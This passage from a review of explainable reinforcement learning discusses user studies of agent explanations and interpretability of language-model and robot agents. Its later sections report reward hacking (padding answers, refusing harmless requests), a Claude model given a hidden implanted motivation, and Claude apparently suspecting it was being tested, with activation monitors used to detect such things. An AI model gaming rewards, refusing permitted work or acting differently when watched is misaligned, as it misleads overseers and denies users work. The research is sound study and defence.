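No test on five jobs could have predicted this, however many episodes it included. Gross and colleagues suggest using such differences to judge explanations objectively. An explanation would pass if it predicted which network fails first, but they leave the link between the rankings and the failures to future work.

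Testing an agent in unfamiliar states sometimes can't distinguish between two mechanisms. Suppose one agent at the fork calculates 7 − 30p, where p is the risk, and compares the result with 3, while another compares p with a stored threshold of 0.133. Both agents choose the same route at every possible risk, and the same one-line decision tree describes both exactly. "It took the short route because it expected a higher return" is true of the first agent. For the second agent, the higher return explains at most why training produced that threshold.

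A researcher has to examine the agents' internals to tell them apart. If the first agent stores the long route's value as an activation, lowering that value from 3 to 1 should make the agent take the short route up to p = 0.2. The second agent has no such activation.

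## Do the explanations help people?

An accurate explanation can still be useless to its readers, like the drones' decision trees with their 1,800 tests. Researchers therefore also evaluate explanations with human participants, and the results depend heavily on the participants' task.

### What can researchers measure?

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask participants how well they understood it or how much they trust the agent. Gyevnar and Towers doubt that such ratings reveal much about practical value, and add that the ratings may vary with participants' backgrounds and the wording of the questions. They want to measure *actionability* instead, which is an explanation's ability to change what people do. Which changes are useful depends on the reader. A developer may need to find a fault, while someone who works alongside the agent needs to coordinate with it.

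| What researchers measure | A question about the fork | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Which way will the agent go at p = 0.12? | People may guess correctly without the explanation |
| Identifying the goal | Is the agent trying to reach the goal or the lava? | Researchers must train several agents on different rewards |
| Finding the cause of an action or failure | What would have to change for it to go the other way? | The explanation may contain the answer |
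| Doing a task better | How many points does a person earn with the agent's help? | People may do well without any explanation |
| Self-reported understanding or trust | How well do you understand the agent? | The answer is only an opinion |

Most objective tests so far have asked people to predict the agent's next action, which is easy to check but often easy to guess. The cautious agent takes the long route at 11 of the twenty risks from 0.01 to 0.20, so a participant who always answers "long" scores 55% without reading anything. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that gets no explanation. If the task isn't predicting the next action, this group could get a plain description of that action instead.

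Good predictions don't prove that an explanation is true. People who wrongly believe the grey-floor agent responds to risk will still predict its choices correctly wherever floor colour matches risk.

Ratings are still worth collecting, because researchers can compare them with performance to see whether people know how much they have understood. Someone who reads that the cautious agent "took the short route because the risk was low" may assume that it weighs the risk correctly and confidently predict the wrong route at p = 0.12. Gyevnar and Towers warn that strong but incorrect beliefs can leave people worse off than no explanation would.

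### Guessing a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people online to work out what an agent was trying to achieve. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill and for each ghost eaten while a pill makes it vulnerable.
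- **Survive:** 0.5 points for every time step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 points for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Participants saw a game position with an explanation and chose one of the four goals, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Everyone answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. One was a video from training that showed the agent in a similar situation and what it went on to do. Another described, in words and a chart, the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps. The other two covered only the next action. One was a sentence describing it, and the other was a saliency map made with SARFA.

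Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, how well each type of explanation had helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when confident or very confident | Average rating of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
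| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

People did better than guessing for every goal only when they saw the videos. With the reward forecasts, they beat chance mostly because they identified the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. Accuracy with the forecasts averaged about 30% for the other three goals.

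With the action descriptions, participants correctly identified the surviving agent's goal 46.5% of the time, but much of this success came from a preference for answering "survive". They chose it in 36% of all their answers to these descriptions, across all agents. Towers and colleagues suspect that people find it easier to believe that an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than that it is trying to die.

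With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People most often thought that the dot-eating agent was after pills and ghosts, that the agent after pills and ghosts was trying to survive, and that the agent trying to die was eating dots. Towers and colleagues point out that a saliency map can help only if the features people associate with a goal are the ones the network relies on for that goal. A map also doesn't show why a feature matters. A nearby ghost matters to an agent that hunts it, flees from it or tries to get caught by it, so the map could highlight the ghost in all three cases.

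The errors with the videos are easier to understand because the agents' strategies overlap. For the dot-eating agent, 41 answers were right and 46 said it was after pills and ghosts, perhaps because any agent that moves through the maze eats some of everything. People did best on the agent that was after pills and ghosts, with 69.3% of answers correct.

### Feeling sure and being right

Participants were confident or very confident in more than half of their answers, but only 38% of those answers were right. With the videos, more confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right. With the action descriptions, however, very confident answers were right only 20.8% of the time, less often than unconfident ones.

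Ratings of understanding were also a poor guide to accuracy. People felt they understood the action descriptions almost as well as the videos, but did little better than chance with the descriptions. The reward forecasts received the lowest ratings but produced the second-highest accuracy. Ranking these methods by ratings alone would have put them in the wrong order. Towers and colleagues note that in two earlier studies, where people compared agents trained on different rewards, participants were also confident but performed poorly.

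Towers and colleagues acknowledge that they asked only four questions per method, that some participants found the instructions confusing, and that they did not check whether participants were still paying attention. The study also had no group that watched ordinary clips of the agent, so the videos may have succeeded only because people learn about goals by watching behaviour, not because of how the method selects the clips.

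The study also treats the reward used in training as the agent's goal, but the CoinRun agents showed that an agent can learn a different goal. If the dot-eating agent had learned to head for pills, an accurate explanation would have led people to the answer the researchers marked as wrong.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

Earlier studies of saliency maps had mixed results. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reported that people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour equally well from plain screenshots and from maps that highlighted objects.

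In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested saliency maps and reward bars, which chart the split action values described earlier. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. The 124 participants were mostly students, and none had studied computer science or taken a course on AI. One group saw the saliency maps, one saw the reward bars, one saw both, and one saw only the game.

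Participants predicted 14 of the agent's decisions. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did, along with any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against a list of basic facts about the agent, such as that it maximises its score.

People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, the reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), but the effect of the saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

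The bars also helped some people find a fault. The agent's values included large penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy, because it learned those values while still making random exploratory moves. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. The evidence that the maps helped in their own way is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen maps. But about half of all participants saw maps, so a split of 10 to 5 could easily be due to chance.

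People who described the agent well did not reliably predict its actions. Their success depended strongly on the situation, and no group clearly improved over the 14 decisions. A longer account of the work, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), reports that the combined explanation required disproportionate mental effort. In some situations, the people who saw both explanations predicted the next action worse than every other group. More information can therefore improve someone's general understanding of an agent and still make a particular action harder to predict.

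### Pictures of what the agent expected

A user who can't retrain an agent may still be able to change its surroundings. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, developed explanations for this purpose. Their agent already has a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

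The researchers trained a second network on the same recordings in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state from the next state and the action between them:

Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

When a user says what the agent should have done, the ordinary world model predicts where that action would have led. The reverse model then works backward from this result to generate an image of the state that would normally have come before it. Suppose an agent that follows grey floors takes the long route at a safe fork with a white floor, and the user asks why it didn't take the short one. The reverse model would probably show the fork with a grey floor, because the agent took the short route only from forks like that, and the user could then see what to change.

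Singh and colleagues tested this with 70 people and an agent that made coffee in a version of the survival game Crafter. They invented recipes with ingredients such as lava so that people couldn't rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, someone had tampered with the agent's surroundings, and the agent failed or worked inefficiently. All participants watched a video and saw four snapshots from it. For the 37 people in the explanation group, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

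| What had changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| An essential object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| An essential object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| **All scenarios** | **64.9%** | **26.5%** |

The researchers hypothesized that people with explanations would identify causes more accurately, be more satisfied, trust the agent more, and find the task less demanding. The results supported all four hypotheses. People with explanations also took no longer than those without, about three and a half minutes per scenario.

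The difference in accuracy is large, but the task suited the explanation unusually well. The researchers trained each agent in a single layout so that any change would confuse it. The reverse model learned from the same layout, so its pictures mostly show the original kitchen. Participants who saw these pictures could compare them with the altered kitchen and spot the difference, while the other group had no picture of the original. Giving that group an ordinary photograph of the original kitchen would show whether the reverse model adds anything.

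The method also doesn't check that the agent would choose the desired action in the state the method draws, though this would be easy to test by giving the agent the picture. Participants didn't try to change the agent's behaviour by rearranging its surroundings, which is the use Singh and colleagues have in mind.

The increase in trust is also hard to interpret. The hypothesis was about trust in the agent, but at least one survey question referred to "the tool", which participants may have taken to mean the error reports. If they were rating the agent, more trust is not clearly a good result, because they had watched it go wrong four times.

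### Learning a robot's policy from wrong examples

People can also learn a policy through practice. Pupils who explain and correct a wrong solution often remember the material better. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tested whether this method also helps people learn the policies of simulated robots.

One robot was a taxi that delivered a package while avoiding mud and sometimes stopping to recharge. The other could pick up a skateboard, which reduced the penalty for each move. Abstract shapes replaced the mud and the recharging stations, so participants had to work out their penalties and rewards from demonstrations.

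Between demonstrations, all 39 participants answered practice questions about the robot's path in a new grid, and anyone who made a mistake saw the correct path. A control group only predicted the path. A second group also explained its predictions in writing. A third group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, then gave the right path and explained it. Narayan chose wrong paths that reflected the most common misconceptions in an earlier study.

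Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 people returned for another one a day or so later. Narayan counted how many predicted paths were optimal and measured *regret*, the difference in return between the robot's best path and the predicted one. Regret distinguishes small mistakes from serious misunderstandings. If someone predicts that the optimal agent at the fork takes the long route, the regret is 2.5 at p = 0.05 but 0.4 at p = 0.12.

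The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Wrong examples did not significantly improve either measure on either test, slow forgetting, make the practice feel more informative, or increase reported mental effort. The control group did slightly worse on the later test than on the earlier one, while the other two groups improved. The differences were far from significant (p = 0.59 for optimal paths and p = 0.23 for regret), although Narayan's abstract presents this pattern as a sign of better retention. Regret fell most in the group that only explained its predictions, but just eight of its 13 members came back for the second test.

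The study was too small to rule out a benefit. Narayan estimates that a future study would need 20 to 40 people per group. All three groups also saw the same demonstrations and corrections, so we can't tell from the result whether those helped.

Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, an approach similar to inverse reinforcement learning. One, for example, decided that a detour to a green shape wasn't worth the extra distance. Only two mostly copied what they had seen in the demonstrations. Those who reasoned about rewards generally made better predictions, although they may have been better at the task to begin with.

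Narayan also noticed during pilot tests that people often rated a practice question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. This could help explain why ratings are a poor guide to learning, since people probably learn more from finding out they were wrong.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Participants in the other studies were learning about agents whose tasks they could easily understand. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether some of the world's best chess players could learn something new from a program that plays better than they do.

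AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a direction v in the network's activations that helps explain why AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another. They take the activations zₜ⁺ at each step of the preferred line and the activations zₜ⁻ at the same steps of a weaker line, then look for the v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that

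v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

For example, if the activations are (2, 5) in the preferred line and (2, 1) in the weaker one, only the second activation distinguishes them, so only the second entry of v needs to be nonzero. Comparing the preferred line with several weaker ones leaves fewer directions that fit by chance. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality.

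They looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these positions probably involve knowledge the program acquired late in training. They then applied two filters.

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. The researchers collected positions in which the same direction v separates the preferred line from a weaker one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. Training on examples of a concept improved the student much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

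The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction v from the main activation patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and again from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, a requirement that removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived both filters. Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero relies on the direction when it chooses a move. Testing that would require a causal intervention.

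Four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved about as many new ones based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

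| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All** | **13 of 52** | **24 of 51** |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later, although the bishop's detour seems to achieve nothing. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

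The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. That would put the average gain less than three standard errors above zero, rather than about seven.

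The study had no control group, so the cause of the gain is also unclear. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or realised that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely search for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

A suitable control would show some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games and then give them the same test. The researchers made this comparison for the student networks but not for people. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so the results can't separate how easy a concept is to learn from how quickly a player learns. The study shows that a few top players agreed with AlphaZero more often after seeing a handful of examples, but not how much of this was due to the concepts or whether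 the change would improve their tournament results.

### Why do the results differ?

SARFA's saliency maps helped skilled players solve chess puzzles in Puri and colleagues' study, but they did not help people identify a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal, probably because the two tasks require different information. Knowing which pieces matter helps a player find a strong chess move, but identifying a goal requires knowing what the agent is trying to do with the things that matter, which the maps don't show.

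At the fork, split action values show what the agent gains from its choice, and a decision tree shows when it would switch. Either explanation would do well or poorly in a study depending on which of these participants were asked about. In the StarCraft II study by Madumal and colleagues, participants predicted the agent's actions better with causal explanations, but another method could have done better if they had been asked a different question.

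A test of an explanation becomes trivial if the explanation fits the question too closely. Singh and colleagues asked people what had changed in the kitchen and gave them a picture of how it looked before the change. Participants in the ReShap study had to find a decision tree's output with the tree in front of them.

The audience and the time available matter too. Grandmasters could learn from examples without commentary because they already knew a lot about chess, and a beginner would probably have learned nothing from them. Information about expected rewards helped Anderson and colleagues' participants, who had a 20-minute tutorial and at least 8 minutes for each decision. Towers and colleagues' participants typically spent 14 minutes on all 16 survey questions, and many found the reward forecasts hard to understand. The forecasts might have helped more after a longer introduction.

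It is harder to tell whether the medium matters. Videos did best in the Ms. Pac-Man study, but they also contained different information from the text and images. Like the videos, the reward forecasts predicted the future, but they did much worse, perhaps because people find events easier to interpret than numbers. To find out, researchers would have to present the same forecast as a video, a chart and a sentence, and ask the same question about each.

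## Do the methods work on language-model and robot agents?

Most of the agents discussed so far chose among a few actions in a game or simulation and learned nearly everything they could do from reinforcement learning. For agents built on language models, and robot policies built on similar networks, the state is a page of text or a camera image, so there is no short list of variables, such as the risk p, on which to fit a decision tree. Their networks have billions of parameters, compared with 4.8 million in Brown and Young's maze agents. Reinforcement learning is often only one stage of their training, and some are trained without it. A language model can also explain its own actions, but that explanation needs the same checks as any other.

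| Agent | What it receives | How it was trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds | A map in text | Predicting text, then reinforcement learning on reasoning; no further training on the grids |
| Llama-2-7B as a chatbot | A user's request | Predicting text, imitating good answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on websites | A task and a list of possible actions | Predicting text, imitating good answers, then reinforcement learning; no further training on the websites |
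| OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA on robots | Camera images and an instruction | Imitating recorded demonstrations |

### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, walk to a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. When the researchers hid part of the grid, the model backtracked needlessly and walked into known dead ends, which would have made it hard to tell whether it lacked the ability or the goal.

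All of the agent's steps were optimal in open grids, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes. Mirroring or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent doesn't depend on a particular layout.

GPT-OSS-20B also succeeded every time it had to fetch a key to unlock a door. But when there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps led towards the key. Langosco and colleagues' agents collected surplus keys after training in which keys were scarce, but Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may have contributed, since they explained at length how to use keys and doors.

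Behaviour alone can't show why an agent makes a wrong move. The agent may be pursuing a different goal, or it may have misread the grid, like the agent at the fork that overestimated every risk. If researchers could read the agent's internal representation of the grid, they could check whether the move made sense given that representation.

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict, from these activations and a square's coordinates, whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating the prediction for every square gave a map of the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer got 75.7% of the squares right, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Walls were unclear on the maps, but the best guess for the agent's or the goal's position was on average less than two steps off.

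A linear probe adds one score for the activations to another for the coordinates, so the activations change the scores of all squares in a grid by the same amount. The probe therefore can't use the activations to pick out the goal's square, however the model stores the map. This means the gap between the probes doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the model stores the map non-linearly.

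### Do the agent's mistakes fit its map?

If the goal is above the agent but the decoded map puts it to the right, a step to the right is wrong on the true grid but sensible on the map. Across grid sizes, an average of 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

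However, the decoded map also makes many correct moves look wrong. The published rates imply the following split for every 100 moves:

| The move is optimal on | 7-by-7 grids | 15-by-15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both the true grid and the decoded map | 89 | 66 |
| Only the true grid | 9 | 13 |
| Only the decoded map | 1 | 13 |
| Neither | 1 | 8 |

If the map captured what the agent believes, the agent's moves should fit the map better than they fit the true grid wherever the two disagree. In the small grids, the moves fit the true grid far better, and in the large ones they fit both about equally well. Some of the map's errors therefore probably come from the probe rather than the agent. The researchers point out that they reduced a blurred map to a single position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps fit more moves than the true grid did,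 but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as optimal.

They also tried to change the agent's moves by patching in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, but patching every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid. The decoded map, unlike the plans Bush and colleagues found in Sokoban, has therefore not passed this kind of causal test.

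A separate probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it. Longer sequences of moves were easier to predict from the activations before the reasoning. So was the map, which was predicted with 75% accuracy before the reasoning and 60% after it. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing its surroundings towards representing the next move.

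The evidence for longer plans is modest. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because paths tend to continue in a straight line. If 70% of moves repeated the previous one, guessing the same direction five times would succeed about 6% of the time.

### IR³: reconstructing what feedback rewarded

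GPT-OSS-20B got its goal from the instructions, but training can also give a language model objectives that nobody wrote down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model may learn a form of *reward hacking*, in which it earns a high score without giving better answers, for example by writing longer ones.

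Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer the reward by comparing the model before and after this training. In the standard account, training multiplies the original probability of a response τ to a request x by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If π₀ is the original model and π_E the trained one, then

R(x,τ) = log[π_E(τ|x) / π₀(τ|x)] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every response to a request. Suppose training raises the probability of a long answer from 10% to 40% and lowers that of a short one from 90% to 60%. The logarithms are 1.386 and −0.405, so the long answer must have earned 1.79 more.

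There are too many possible responses to calculate this for each one, so IR³ trains a separate network to estimate R. The network sees one response from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to pick out the trained model's. It gives response i the probability

P(i) = exp R(x,τᵢ) / Σ exp R(x,τⱼ)

where the sum runs over all five. If one answer is long and four are short, the long one should get 6/(6 + 4) = 60%, because exp(1.79) is about 6.

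The constant c(x) cancels out, so the inferred rewards are ambiguous only by an arbitrary amount per request. But an objective won't appear in the reward if the original model already pursued it and training didn't change this.

A sparse autoencoder then breaks the last hidden layer of the reward network into features fᵢ. Since the network's final step is a weighted sum, the reward splits into one contribution per feature:

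R(x,τ) ≈ Σ ωᵢ fᵢ(x,τ) + constant

To find the features behind reward hacking, the researchers collect roughly 100 to 500 hacked responses and compare each feature's average contribution to the reward on those responses with its usual contribution. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on the hacked responses and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, a feature that usually adds 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would be flagged if it added 0.6 on hacked responses. These features belong to the reward network, so they describe how training changed the language model's behaviour, not its internal workings.

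### How well does IR³ detect reward hacking?

Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five known reward models and found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 between the recovered and true rewards. They also trained new language models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models to the originally trained ones in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

The next table shows how well three scores separate hacked responses from normal ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random hacked response scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

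| Type of hacking | Original reward score | Simple rule for this type | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a simulated faulty reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Writing overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The abstract also claims a precision above 90%, but the detection results contain no such figure.

Further evidence for the features comes from penalising them in additional training, which cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused about nine in ten harmful ones. The method's main limitation is that it needs examples of the hacking it is meant to detect. It can identify the features behind a known problem, such as padding or unnecessary caveats, but may miss a kind of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

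### A web agent that acts on missing page elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a task on a live website and a list of the actions available on the page. In 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when it had to find a used Tesla, it tried to type into a nonexistent search box when it could have clicked on "Shop". Many of these actions would have made sense on a different page.

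A linear probe could predict invalid actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model began writing its answer. Adding the direction of a similar probe to the activations corrected 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. Out of 1,000 actions, 326 would normally be invalid. Steering would correct 277 of these and make 47 valid actions invalid, leaving 96 invalid actions in total. A corrected action exists on the page but may still be the wrong choice.

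The direction depended on how the prompt presented the actions, so it was not a general signal that an element does not exist. When the researchers changed the list from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering had much less effect.

Attempts to trace the cause of the invalid actions were less successful. The best combination of changes to specific parts of the network corrected only 8.9% of them, so the computation seems to be spread across the network. The source of the information behind valid actions also varied. Scrambling the action list often changed a valid choice, but in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no features that explained the errors.

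Controlled comparisons are hard to set up on live websites. Researchers can change one square in a Sokoban level and leave the rest alone, but one different click on a website leads to a different page and history, so the two runs are no longer comparable after a single step. Aghzal and colleagues can predict and often prevent this failure, but they can't fully explain it.

### Naming the features of robot policies

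Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements of a robot arm. OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA learned these movements from demonstrations. They have no action values, which HIGHLIGHTS uses to select important moments, and no reward to split into types. Researchers can still examine their activations.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* gives sparse autoencoder features names from a fixed list, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". A name must be true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, including in episodes not used to choose the name.

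The researchers then forced features to stay strongly active while the simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 directions. In π0.5, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Forcing a feature named for +x movement lowered the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%. The name correctly predicted the robot's next movement, but someone who used it to control the robot would have moved the arm the opposite way.

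A monitor can use the same features to raise an alarm when their activity departs from that of successful attempts. For π0.5 in simulation, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.991, about the same as one that used all the activations, and gave half as many false alarms. On a physical robot, the main version's AUROC was only 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, and the uncertainty range included chance. The operator had stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of its frames showed the failure.

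The features can also help explain failures. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If the feature for closing is active and the one for being near the bowl is not, the method's explanation is that the policy decided to close too early. But the naming rule requires a feature to be active in only 5% of the moments when its concept is true, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the policy failed to represent the bowl as near.

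A language model turns the record of named features into a short note. For OpenVLA, the notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a mechanical rule applied to the same record. The researchers attribute this to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover every phase of a task.

### Can the features warn in time?

A warning is useful only if someone can still prevent the failure. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, therefore estimated a point of no return for each failed attempt by OpenVLA. They restored saved simulator states, ran the policy several times from each one, and looked for the point after which it almost never succeeded.

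Before that point, sparse features separated future failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. A sensitive alarm detected 88% of the failures in time but also went off in 64% of the successful attempts. A stricter alarm went off in 14% of the successful attempts but detected only 33% of the failures in time. Some of the signal may come from features that identify the task, since OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of its attempts to put away a book and 12% of its attempts to put two moka pots on a stove.

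Rogers and colleagues also looked for features that accompany failure. Of the 30 attempts in which one feature was most active, 29 failed, and the robot typically stood almost still beside an object. A model that processes images and text described what happened as such features became active. These descriptions predicted the features' activity in new clips with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions. The researchers didn't change the features, so the features may be signs of failure rather than causes.

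Sparse features can also leave out information that a policy needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced the activations in one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them while the robot was acting. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to between 0% and 35%, depending on the layer, although the reconstructions captured at least 91% of the variation in the activations. π0.5, by contrast, still succeeded in over 95% of attempts.

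Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the policies produce actions. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong value, and such errors add up. π0.5 outputs continuous movements. For OpenVLA, an explanation based on these features may omit details that are small in the activations but essential to the task.

### Translating activations into text

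All of these methods give researchers numbers or features to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn activations directly into text. Two copies of the language model under study are trained together, one to describe a list of activations in words and the other to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Both are rewarded when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

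*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that this training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable or faithful, although its tests found that the descriptions became more informative. A good reconstruction also doesn't show which information the model uses. At the fork, the description "low risk, grey floor" might rebuild an agent's activations perfectly without revealing whether the low risk or the grey floor determines its route.

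Anthropic tested the method on a version of its model Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor with the descriptions, but without the training data that had implanted the motivation, found it in 12% to 15% of attempts. With other tools, the auditor succeeded in less than 3%.

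The descriptions can also contain things that a model leaves out of its own account. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this. In real conversations, fewer than 1% did. This difference suggests the descriptions pick up something real. But the copy that writes them is also a capable language model, so it may itself be inferring from the activations that the situation looks artificial.

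Some descriptions are wrong and mention phrases that never appeared in the conversation. Readers can check such details against the text, but they can't easily check a false claim about the model's reasoning, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with independent methods. The method also takes a lot of compute. It writes hundreds of tokens for every list of activations, so running it on every token of a long conversation is impractical.

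A simpler technique, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear formula per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that filters out noisy readings. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Another is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output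 may reveal less. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.
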